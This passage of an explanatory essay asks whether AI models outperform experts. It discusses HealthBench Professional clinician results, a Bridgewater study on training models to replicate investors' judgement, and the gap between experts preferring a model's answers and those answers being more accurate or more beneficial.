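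The physicians had better conditions in HealthBench Professional. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that they had unlimited time and internet access but still scored about 15 points below the version of ChatGPT made for clinicians. About a third of the cases came from doctors who were trying to expose the models' weaknesses, which should have helped the physicians, if anything. But without that version's special set-up, which includes a search of medical literature, the underlying model, GPT-5.4, led the physicians by only about four points.

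### Copying an investor's judgement

The hedge fund Bridgewater wants to build an artificial investor that can "meet or exceed" its human experts. Its joint study with the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (2026), covers six much smaller tasks, such as deciding whether a news article matters to a senior investor or where the standard text in an email begins.

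Leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were right about half the time when they had only a plain description of each task. Instructions written by Bridgewater's experts raised their accuracy to the mid-70s, and the best model reached 78.2%. The researchers then trained an open model, Qwen3-235B, on labelled examples, and it reached 84.7%. They argue that instructions convey only the intuition that experts can put into words, while examples convey more. If so, doctors' verdicts on whole replies could teach a model some things that their rubrics leave out.

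The study also used a model to find errors in the labels it was trained on. Bridgewater first bought labels from non-experts, and many were wrong. The researchers trained a model on these labels, tested it on the same examples and sent the cases where it disagreed with the labels to their investors. The model had learned enough of the general pattern to expose some of the errors, but an expert still had to decide whether the model or the label was right.

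None of this can show that the model surpasses the investors, because "accuracy" in the study means agreement with their labels. If each task were a yes-or-no decision and the model disagreed with the investors on 153 of 1,000 documents, it would score 84.7% no matter who was right about those 153. The model would be the better judge only if it were right about at least 77 of them. To find out, researchers would have to check the disagreements against something other than the investors' opinions, such as later market movements.

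The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out that the figures also come from the companies' own internal evaluation. They are good evidence that a model can learn a particular group's judgement, and that general-purpose models hadn't already learned it from public text.

### Preferred, accurate or beneficial

"Better than the experts" can mean three things for the person with the bad knee. Surgeons might prefer the chatbot's reply to a colleague's. The chatbot might be more accurate, for example by correctly predicting more often than surgeons do whether exercise will relieve the pain. Or its advice might be more beneficial, leaving people who receive it with less pain or fewer regrets than people who ask a surgeon.

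Evidence that people prefer a model's answers is the easiest to collect. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, patients used five-point scales to rate answers to questions about weight-loss surgery. They gave the model's answers 4.5 for completeness and 4.1 for empathy, and gave physicians' answers 3.4 and 3.2. Specialists likewise rated AMIE above primary care physicians on most measures.

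Experts can prefer one set of answers without finding it more accurate. In *Evaluation of DeepSeek with a RAG-based knowledge base in preoperative assessment*, senior orthopaedic surgeons rated answers about patients awaiting joint replacement. They found DeepSeek's reasoning models' answers more helpful and more complete than its ordinary chat models' answers, but not significantly more correct. The attorney editors' ratings of Thomson followed the same pattern.

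Showing that a model is more accurate than experts requires a correct answer that doesn't depend on the judges' preferences. Microsoft checked its diagnostic system against the published diagnosis of each case. The system named the right disease far more often than the physicians did, although the physicians had to work without reference sources. This is better evidence of surpassing experts than any preference rating, but only for diagnosis.

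Accurate advice doesn't always help people, either. In the Oxford study, people who used the chatbots named a relevant condition far less often than the models did alone. In the Kenyan trial, the AI tool improved experts' ratings of treatment plans but did not clearly improve patients' recovery.
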